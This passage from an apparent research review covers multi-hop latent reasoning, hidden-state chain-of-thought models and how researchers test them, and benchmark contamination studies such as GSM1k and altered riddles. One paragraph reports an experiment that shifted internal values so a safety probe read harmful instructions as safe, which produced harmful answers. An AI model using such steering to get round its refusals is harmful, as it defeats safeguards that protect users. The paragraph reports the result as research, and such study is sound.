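They then scored each model only on questions for which it got both single facts right. The best models answered 80% of these correctly when the bridge was a country, as in the Harper question, but only 5% when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. An average over all questions would therefore have depended mainly on the mix of question types. The models also formed an internal representation of the bridge more often on the question types they did well on, which is some evidence that they were using it.

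Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, conclude from this work that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' performance on unfiltered questions. They add that searching for documents in something as large as a training set is too difficult to support strong conclusions.

The guessing filter can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model knows both facts behind 80 questions and answers 40 of them correctly, or 50%. Without the person's name, it gets 30 right, including 25 of those 40. Dropping the 30 leaves 50 questions, of which the model answered 15 correctly, or 30%. But the model may have answered some of the 25 by combining the two facts when it had the name, and the filter removes those too.

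### Inventing the facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the search for co-occurrence by making up the facts, so no earlier training text can contain the answers to their questions. They fine-tuned models (trained finished models further) on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in.

They made 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-step question, answered once with written steps and once without. This was meant to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the two single facts, and the two-step questions formed the held-out set. With 30 wordings of each question and answer, the training data came to 68,580 pairs.

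The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and did well on the held-out questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they scored at chance.

A model could begin to favour the right city without its accuracy rising, if it still ranked another city higher. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers therefore compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so there was no sign of partial success either.

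The order of a transformer's layers does not seem to fully explain the failure. If a model looks up Russ's spouse in a late layer and Hay's birthplace in an early one, it finds Hay too late to look up her birthplace. But if models stored facts at random depths, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed. Adding a training signal that rewarded the model for representing "Hay" internally when asked about Russ's spouse failed too. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

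### When models succeed

Llama did better when both facts in a chain were always in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as combining facts, but their own explanation suggests that when Russ and Showing appear together, the model can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ. The co-occurrence filter is designed to exclude this association, so the result is weak evidence of two-step reasoning.

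Llama also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, mixed in random order with those from ten other chains. Here the model had to connect the facts but not recall them.

The strongest evidence comes from combining an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama could already name Scala's creator, but no text could have linked him to the fictional person.

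Across 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It got roughly 20% of the two-step questions right. Its loss was also much lower on the correct answers than on randomly chosen ones, and a model that had only learned which answers are common could not achieve this.

Balesni and colleagues write that shortcuts could not have produced this result. This claim is slightly too strong for some of the questions. In one of their examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might guess the country from the name. But a surname doesn't help a model guess someone's favourite programming language, and the general conclusion that Llama can combine two separately learned facts seems sound.

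The paper's first version, also from 2024, was called *The Two-Hop Curse*. The revised version warns that success on real facts may come from memorised answers, and that failure on invented facts may come from the artificial way the model learned them.

### Why new facts are hard to combine

To answer the two-step question "Where was Russ's spouse born?", the model must first identify the spouse as Hay and then recall where Hay was born. Balesni and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the name "Hay" but not to represent Hay in a form the second step can use.

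*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested a similar idea by changing facts about existing subjects. After learning that a person was now a citizen of Japan, a model could name the new country but often failed to name its head of state. In 25 to 56% of their wrong answers, the models gave the bridge, such as "Japan". Three models with 7 to 8 billion weights got about 30% of these questions right after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 51 to 54% on the same chains before the facts were changed.

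Shi then took the internal values that the original model has when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence and inserted them into the trained models at the end of the phrase describing the person's country. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the test, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy to about 55%, from between 21 and 28% depending on the training method. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The model could therefore still do the second step when it was given the result of the first.

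Shi also trained models to form this representation themselves. On the test by Balesni and colleagues that combines an invented fact with a real one, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 17% to 49%. When the question named the real entity directly, leaving only one step, the model scored 67%. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the model had learned the new facts. But this can't fully explain the failure with two invented facts, because Shi's method copies the model's existing representation of a real entity, and the model has no such representation of Hay.

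Experiments on networks trained from scratch suggest that lack of practice with the second fact is another cause. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught an eight-layer transformer invented facts about symbols. It learned every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-step training questions. The researchers then tested it on new combinations of facts.

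| First fact practised in two-step questions | Second fact practised in two-step questions | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | reached perfect accuracy, after a delay |
| no | yes | improved later, but only partly |
| yes | no | stayed near chance |
| no | no | stayed near chance |

This resembles the earlier result of He, Zhang and colleagues, whose networks could use a newly learned fact as the first step but not as the second. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that when the network answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact, which they would have to do in the second step. When the researchers made the upper and lower halves share weights, so that the network in effect ran twice, it learned to handle all four kinds of combination.

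*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in models tested on facts about 100,000 invented people. The models could recall who someone's friend was and when that friend was born, but they almost always failed to give the friend's birthday directly if the people had been left out of the two-step training questions. More training does help, but Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the amount of training data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

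Success with an invented fact is stronger evidence that a model combined facts than success with real ones, because the model cannot have memorised the answer. Failure is more informative with real facts, because the model learned them in the ordinary way. The 5% score on questions with a year as the bridge is therefore harder to dismiss than the chance-level scores on Russ and Hay, at least for the models of 2024.

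### Current models

Small models still do badly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years and states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then give the birth year of one of the other three, so it has to combine two facts from the prompt but doesn't have to remember any from training. Among models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens, only the largest transformers got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

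Larger models do much better, even with facts they must recall. A newer kind of test is designed to make co-occurrence unlikely by joining real facts in ways that people rarely write about. One such question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5% on a set of questions like this. The model scores here are for answers given without written steps.

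| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models tested were at or near chance on questions with four steps. Claude Opus 4.5 got 97% of the whole set right when it could write out its reasoning, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more tokens to compute over. Without it, Gemini's two-step score was 46%. Users can't switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so the test counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning may still have gone unreported and raised the scores, but the chance is small.

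OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, can manage longer chains. In one series of questions, it had to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number. Each new version of the question replaced the most specific clue with a description that took another step to work out. According to OpenAI's interface, the model used no hidden reasoning.

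| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same capital, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same again, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row is a single question asked 20 or 50 times, so the percentages measure how reliably a model answers that question, not how well it does on questions of that length. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves few plausible elements, and Astra's 20% in the last row could be guessing. But the right answer is the same in all four rows, so a model that simply favoured that element would have scored about the same on each. Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew longer, which is what we would expect if it was working through the steps and sometimes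 making a mistake.

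## Models that reason in hidden states: planted cues and interventions

Writing out reasoning steps helps a model partly because each token gives it another pass through its layers. Some researchers train models that get the extra passes without producing text.

A language model's last layer produces a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers. Normally the model uses this vector to choose a token, and the token becomes the next input. In COCONUT, a method from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), the vector itself becomes the next input. After a fixed number of these hidden steps, often six, the model gives its answer in text. Training starts from worked solutions and replaces the written steps with vectors in stages, beginning with the first step, until none are left. Training favours vectors that help predict the rest of the solution,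 but doesn't require them to encode the steps they replace.

*CODI* (2025) describes a method without stages, which trains one model in two modes at once. As the teacher, the model writes out its steps. As the student, it uses hidden vectors instead. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = αL<sub>teacher</sub> + βL<sub>student</sub> + γL<sub>KD</sub>

The first two measure errors in the teacher's text and the student's answer. The third measures how much the two modes' internal values differ at a single token just before the answer.

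Models are faster when they reason in hidden states instead of writing out their steps. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compared versions of Llama 3.2 1B on school word problems. The version that wrote out its steps got 59% right using an average of 30 tokens, while the CODI version, which reasons in hidden states, got 56% right using an average of 13.

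A right answer doesn't show that the vectors carried the reasoning, because the model can still use the question when it answers. It may have computed the answer while reading the question, or used a cue in it.

### A passage about the answer

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, planted such a cue in HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts. For each training question, GPT-4o wrote a passage of at least 400 words about the right answer, such as Los Angeles, without revealing that it was the answer. The researchers used the COCONUT method to train Llama 3 8B on the questions with these passages placed before them. They trained a second model without the passages, then tested both on 3,000 other questions.

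| Test condition | Trained without passages | Trained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Passage about the right answer | just over 60% | nearly 100% |
| No passage | just over 60% | 13% |
| Passage about a wrong answer | just over 60% | nearly 0% |

The model trained with passages had learned to name whatever the passage was about. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a test drawn from the same distribution as its training data. Without a passage it did far worse than the other model, so reliance on the cue had replaced an ability that the same training could have preserved.

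Zhang and colleagues suspect that hidden steps encourage such shortcuts. In the first epoch, when the model still wrote all its steps, it gave the planted wrong answer to 20% of the questions. From the second epoch, when training began to replace written steps with vectors, it gave the planted answer nearly every time. But by then the model had also trained on the passages for twice as long, and only one of up to six written steps had become a vector.

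Separating these explanations would require a model that writes out every step, trained on the same passages for just as long, and ideally another that answers directly. The researchers trained neither. Both would probably have learned the cue too, because naming the subject of the passage correctly answers every training question, and ordinary models have learned much weaker cues from the wording of SNLI. The experiment therefore shows that a model with hidden steps can still learn a shortcut, but not that the hidden steps cause it to do so.

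The same doubt applies to an MMLU experiment that made C the right answer to about 75% of the training questions and left the test set balanced. C made up about 70% of the model's wrong answers, compared with about 30% after balanced training. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, whereas a model that always chose C would have scored about 25%. So the model seems to have chosen C mainly when it didn't know the answer, which was a sensible guess given its training data.

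### Swapping the reasoning between questions

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the content of the vectors matters. They trained four models on logic puzzles, then gave them 1,000 MMLU questions and randomly swapped the reasoning steps between questions.

| Model | Written steps: accuracy before and after | Answers changed | Hidden steps: accuracy before and after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
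| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

This is good evidence that the models hardly used the vectors on these questions. But the models had learned to use vectors on logic puzzles, and many MMLU questions depend more on recalling a fact than on a chain of steps. The large drop with written steps doesn't prove that the models reason through the text. Liu's small models copied a wrong number from the end of their working, and these models may also have chosen whichever option the borrowed text supported.

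In another test, the researchers gave the models harmful instructions and shifted their internal values until a probe classified the instruction as safe. Llama 3 then gave a harmful answer in 50% of cases when they shifted the values at written steps and 5% when they shifted them at hidden steps. For Qwen, the rates were 12% and 10%. Deciding whether to refuse a request hardly requires several steps, so this test is weak evidence about reasoning.

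### Answering without the vectors

A more direct test is to remove the vectors from a model while it does the task it was trained for. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of GPT-2 in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. The tasks were ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories (with rules such as "every zumpus is a jompus"), and GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems. As a control, they trained a model in the same stages as COCONUT but replaced the vectors with fixed learned tokens, so nothing was fed back.

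| Model | Logic puzzles | Hidden steps removed | Word problems | Hidden steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens (control) | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the logic puzzles, the models didn't need the hidden steps. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* likewise reports 96.6% accuracy for COCONUT without them. Yet these puzzles had given COCONUT its clearest advantage over written reasoning, and its developers had suggested that the vectors explore several paths through the categories in parallel.

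COCONUT and CODI learn from worked solutions, while the direct-answer models that researchers compare them with usually see only questions and answers. To remove this difference, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each of their models to answer in three modes: directly, with written steps and with hidden steps. On the logic puzzles, the direct mode did as well as COCONUT's hidden mode and came within 0.4 points of CODI's. The advantage of hidden steps over direct answering thus seems to come from the training, not from the extra computation at test time.

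*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses "shortcut behaviour" to describe a model doing well without its latent vectors. Such a model may not be relying on a cue, because it could work through the categories in its ordinary layers as it reads the puzzle. To find a shortcut in the usual sense, researchers would need a shifted test, in which the cue no longer predicts the answer.

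The word problems are different, since COCONUT lost most of its accuracy on them when Aswal and colleagues removed the vectors. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, also found a difference between tasks when they set one vector at a time to zero. In several models this changed 10 to 20% or more of answers to word problems, but it mostly changed fewer than 10% of answers to commonsense questions.

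### Reading the steps from the vectors

Since the vectors matter for word problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read the intermediate steps from them. They passed each vector through the model's output layer, which turns it into a ranking of tokens, and kept the top ten.

In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The correct working is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The researchers counted this working as present if they found each result among the decoded tokens and the numbers used to calculate it either earlier in those tokens or in the question.

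They found a correct solution in 65 to 93% of the problems the models got right, depending on the model, and in 24 to 36% of those they got wrong. As a control, they searched for the working of five other problems of the same length. They found at least one of these in only 2 to 8% of cases, so the top ten tokens don't contain enough numbers to match just any working.

A second method doesn't require knowing the solution in advance. The researchers guess which calculation a vector encodes, change a number in the question and check whether the decoded result changes to match. If Carmen solves 4 crosswords, the decoded 30 should become 40. They could confirm a complete solution in 93% of the problems that the COCONUT version of GPT-2 answered correctly when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and in 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rate for the COCONUT version of Llama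 was up to 49 points lower.

Because these checks change the question rather than changing the vector directly, they show only that the vector reflects the calculation. The answer might still come from somewhere else in the network.

Aswal and colleagues found that readable values also appear in models that don't feed vectors back. Their control with fixed tokens contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI did, yet removing those tokens lowered its score on word problems by only five points. They also question a pattern in *Scratchpad Thinking*, which describes CODI as alternating between steps that store numbers and steps that calculate with them. They found a similar alternation in COCONUT and even in a GPT-2 trained only on written steps.

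They conclude that, without matched controls and interventions, a readable pattern doesn't establish how a model reasons. But removing a model's vectors has limits as an intervention. If the model still answers correctly, another part of the network may have done the computation the vectors normally do. A vector can also influence the answer without making it more accurate. One COCONUT variant, trained with its stages partly mixed, improved from 31% to 39% on word problems when the researchers removed its vectors.

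### Predicting the new answer

A better intervention is to change one intermediate value and predict the answer that should result. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model on chains of calculations modulo 50. Each step multiplies the current value by the next number and adds 1.

For the numbers 7, 4 and 6, the intermediate value is 7 × 4 + 1 = 29, and the answer is 29 × 6 + 1 = 175, which is 25 modulo 50. For 5, 3 and 6, the intermediate value is 16 and the answer is 97, or 47 modulo 50. Suppose a researcher runs the first problem but replaces a hidden vector with the one from the second. If that vector carries the intermediate value, the model should calculate 16 × 6 + 1 and answer 47. If the vector is only a placeholder, the answer should stay 25. If the change merely disrupts the model, the model could give any answer.

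Liang and Pan swapped the internal values in many such pairs, which shared the last number but had different intermediate values. The model gave the predicted answer in 90% of cases when they swapped the values at the marker that opens the hidden steps, 80% at the first vector and 72% at the second. By the fifth vector, the rate was below 1%, presumably because the model had already used the value.

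Both problems end in 6, so the swapped vector could have carried the finished answer, 47, instead of the intermediate value, 16. Another test makes this unlikely. Liang and Pan changed the last number in the question and then restored the vectors from the original run. The original answer never came back, though it should have at least sometimes if the vectors had contained it. The last number seems to reach the answer separately, through attention.

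Taking the vector from a problem with a different last number would avoid this ambiguity. The numbers 5, 3 and 9 also give 16 as the intermediate value, but their answer is 45. Inserting that vector into the first problem should still produce 47, which is not the answer to either problem.

In December 2025, researchers tried something close to this on word problems with a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B. In one problem, a team has 3 members, recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The solution takes three steps: 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The third vector tended to encode the first result and the fifth vector the second. The researchers replaced the fifth vector with an average over other problems that had a different second result. If the second result in those problems was 12, the model should now answer 8 + 12 = 20. The model gave the predicted answer far more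 often than after a random replacement, but still not very often. The effect may have been limited because the question was unchanged and still had 24 as its answer.

Replacing more of the hidden reasoning doesn't always have a larger effect. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) moved the entire hidden sequence from one problem to another, and only 2.5% of the answers changed, compared with 95% for written steps. They describe the hidden vectors as faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps, and still see a transfer of reasoning because the probabilities shifted towards the other problem's answer in 48% of cases. That is no evidence of a transfer if shifts towards and away from that answer are equally likely by chance.

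### Longer chains

In chains of two or three steps, Liang and Pan's model usually formed each intermediate value. In chains of four or more steps, including those with 31, they could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate values from the vectors.

Arithmetic modulo 50 lets a model ignore some of the early steps. If the current value is 7 and the next number is 10, the result is 7 × 10 + 1 = 71, or 21 modulo 50. Starting from 12 gives 121, which is also 21. Ten different starting values lead to 21 here, so the step loses much of the information from earlier steps. This happens whenever the multiplier shares a factor with 50, as 29 of the numbers from 1 to 49 do. A model that tracks only the last few steps can therefore often get the answer right. With a prime modulus, no step loses information in this way.

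Liang and Pan trained separate models for each modulus on chains of up to 32 numbers. The second column below gives the share of possible multipliers that erase information.

| Modulus | Erasing multipliers | Written steps | CODI | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0% | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 47 (prime) | 0% | 90.9% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 49 | 13% | 100% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 59% | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
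| 48 | 66% | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |

CODI did best where the early steps mattered least. Modulus 46 fits this pattern less well, since CODI scored only 17% there even though 51% of the multipliers erase information. But nearly all of those multipliers merge values only in pairs, so they erase little.

The model may not ignore the early steps completely. When Liang and Pan changed an early number in the question and restored some of the original vectors, accuracy partly recovered, so the vectors still carried some information about that number. The late intermediate values seem to depend on training with written steps. They remained when the researchers stopped matching the two modes' internal values, but disappeared when the researchers also removed the teacher's written steps.

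### Training the vectors more directly

If COCONUT and CODI can answer without relying on their vectors because training barely constrains those vectors, stricter training might help. Cui and colleagues compared these two methods with two that supervise the vectors more closely. SIM-CoT trains each vector so that a decoder can reconstruct the corresponding written step from it. CoLaR trains vectors to match averages of the written tokens' representations. They then added strong random noise to the hidden reasoning just before the answer. These are their results for Llama 3.2 1B.

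| Method | Supervision | Word problems | With noise | Logic puzzles | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | weak | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | weak | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | strong | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | strong | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| Written steps | – | 61.7% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.4% |

The noise was more than 100 times as large as a typical vector, so it may have done more than erase information. The model with written steps fell to 0.4% on the logic puzzles, where chance is about 50%, so the noise must have disrupted its ability to produce any sensible answer. If a score barely changes under such noise, that is good evidence that the model didn't need the damaged values. When the score falls sharply, there is weaker evidence that those values contained the reasoning.

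Removing the hidden steps altogether avoids the problem of noise. Without them, CoLaR's accuracy fell to nearly zero on word problems and to about chance on logic puzzles, while the other three methods' accuracy on the puzzles barely changed. SIM-CoT is strongly supervised but could do the puzzles without its hidden vectors, so strong supervision doesn't guarantee that a model needs them.

Cui and colleagues also argue that strong supervision leaves the vectors less room to represent several possible solutions. They sampled 100 answers per word problem from each model and counted the distinct ones. With GPT-2, the strongly supervised CoLaR averaged 3.2 distinct answers and CODI averaged 13.0, as they expected. But SIM-CoT, which is also strongly supervised, averaged 13.6, and with Llama, CoLaR gave more distinct answers than CODI.

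## School arithmetic problems: writing a new test to the old recipe

In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, the set of school word problems used in several of the studies above. Newer language models may have trained on these problems and their answers. Outsiders usually can't check this, but they can write a new test set that follows the same recipe. A model that has memorised the old answers should do worse on the new questions, but so should a model that has memorised nothing if the new questions are harder.

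### Writing GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. The researchers estimated how many calculation steps each GSM8K problem takes, then showed human writers three problems with the same number of steps and asked them to write a similar one. They did not use language models to write any of the problems.

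A second person solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this step and 1,375 of those passed a final audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K, which makes them harder for models, so the researchers dropped another 170 to match the answer sizes.

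The researchers then checked whether the new problems matched the old ones in style and difficulty. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. The sample was small, so the new problems could still be somewhat harder. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K was released also did about equally well on both sets, but they were too weak to solve many problems in either.

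### Which models lost accuracy

The largest drops were about 8 percentage points. Nearly all versions and sizes of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, did about as well on both sets.

For a model that gets 80% right, chance alone can produce a gap of about 3 points on sets of this size. A gap that recurs across a model family is therefore better evidence than a gap in one model.

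Memorisation explained only part of the success of even the worst-affected models. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many weights.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a gap. It seems unlikely that the company removed test questions from the training data of its largest model alone, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models can solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. If so, a model with no gap may still have been trained on test questions.

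To look for memorisation more directly, the researchers measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test questions, since models usually give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that found the questions more probable tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. (The abstract gives 0.36 as a squared correlation, which would mean a stronger relationship, but the main text's version fits better with the other statistics.)

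The exceptions suggest that the gaps also have other causes. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral-based model, had one of the largest gaps but assigned the GSM8K questions fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores reasoning steps, which may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models assigned the questions high probability and had almost no gap, although their public training data contain a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also raise a benchmark score without training on its questions, by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best.

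### Rebuilding ImageNet

GSM1k followed an earlier experiment on image recognition. By 2019, researchers had competed for almost ten years on the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks in which a model must name what a picture shows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images from the same sources and repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

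They divide such a fall into three parts:

fall in accuracy = effect of reusing the old test + difference between the two sets + chance

With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for at most about one point of the drop in accuracy. To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared many models. The ranking hardly changed, and better models lost slightly less accuracy, whereas the newest models should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted them to the old images. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. This is good evidence against growing overfitting, although reuse of the old test could still have inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

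The new images were probably harder. For ImageNet, online workers had selected the candidate images that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same candidates, using different rules for how many workers had to select an image. In the original test set, workers selected each image 71% of the time on average.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection rate | Average change in accuracy |
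|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection rate | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled images, yet accuracy varied by 14 points depending on the rule. Someone who had built only the first set might have blamed memorisation for the whole drop in accuracy.

### What matching can and cannot fix

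*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a bias in the matching that was meant to make the new set as difficult as the original. The two sets had nearly the same measured selection rate, but when Engstrom and colleagues measured the rates again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall remained unexplained.

This kind of bias arises when researchers match on a noisy measurement. Suppose that in the long run workers would select three quarters of the candidate images 50% of the time and the other quarter 70% of the time. The researchers show each image to ten workers and keep those that exactly seven select. Some of the 50% images get seven votes by luck, and because they are three times as common, they make up 57% of the images kept. The new set appears to have a selection rate of 70%, but its true average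 is 59%.

Researchers can also match tests only on the properties they measure. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, but two three-step problems can differ in how confusing their wording is. Their checking may even have made GSM1k easier than GSM8K, because it removed a third of the problems, including any that people often got wrong. Errors in GSM8K's answer key would have a similar effect, because a model that calculates correctly loses points on those questions unless it has memorised the key. Later researchers estimated that about 5% of GSM8K's answers are wrong. A model could therefore gain a few points from memory on GSM8K and still score no higher on it than on GSM1k.

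Comparing models with similar GSM8K scores partly solves this problem. Harder questions should lower their scores by similar amounts, but in the GSM1k study some lost several points while others lost almost none. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain that, unless the new test happens to contain more of the kinds of problems that certain model families are bad at.

Even a perfectly matched fresh test set is still a same-distribution test, so it can't expose shortcuts.

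### Rewording the questions

Researchers can reword old questions and keep the answers instead of writing new questions. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) did this with 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o paraphrased each question twice, and in one of the two versions it also replaced key names with descriptions.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Names replaced |
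|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

Reddy and Karmakar interpret the drops in accuracy as a sign that the models rely on familiar wording. In law and ethics, accuracy fell by 19.8 points when descriptions replaced names, but each subject had only about 17 questions. A rewrite that drops a necessary detail or changes the right answer would also lower the score. Only DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which wrote the rewrites, did better on the paraphrases.

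Some of the figures look unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 is a strong reasoning model, so a score close to the 25% chance level probably comes from an error in reading its answers. The paper's results by subject also give a higher average for the original questions, 66.0%, which would make the fall 11.5 points instead of 7.0. The study is weak evidence of memorisation, and it doesn't cover the newest models.

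### Riddles without the trick

A better design makes the memorised answer wrong. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

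Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times. They got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't one. The 100 human participants got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered versions. Since people found the altered riddles easier, the models' lower scores on them are unlikely to be due to greater difficulty.

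The comparison on the original riddles is less fair, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but the models had probably memorised many of them. To test this, they gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue, much as others have tested Qwen models on the MATH-500 benchmark. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. When a model had memorised a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version, as we would expect if it was retrieving a stored answer.

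Questions that end in "How is this possible?" also encourage a model to look for a trick, even if it has never seen the riddle. The models had to answer without extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest fall, and usually recognised that the altered riddles had no trick.

### Guessing the wrong options

Another test checks whether a model has memorised the benchmark itself. Researchers hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. The exact wording of a wrong option is hard to work out, so a model that reproduces it may have seen the question before.

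Reddy and Karmakar hid answer options in 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to restore them. Five of the models reproduced 13 to 21% of the hidden options exactly, and DeepSeek-R1 reproduced none. They also hid a word in each question, which the same five models restored 50 to 62% of the time. Counting partial matches and success on either test, they report signs of memorisation in 72.5% of questions. That figure is probably much too high, because a model can guess many missing words from the rest of the sentence without having memorised the question.

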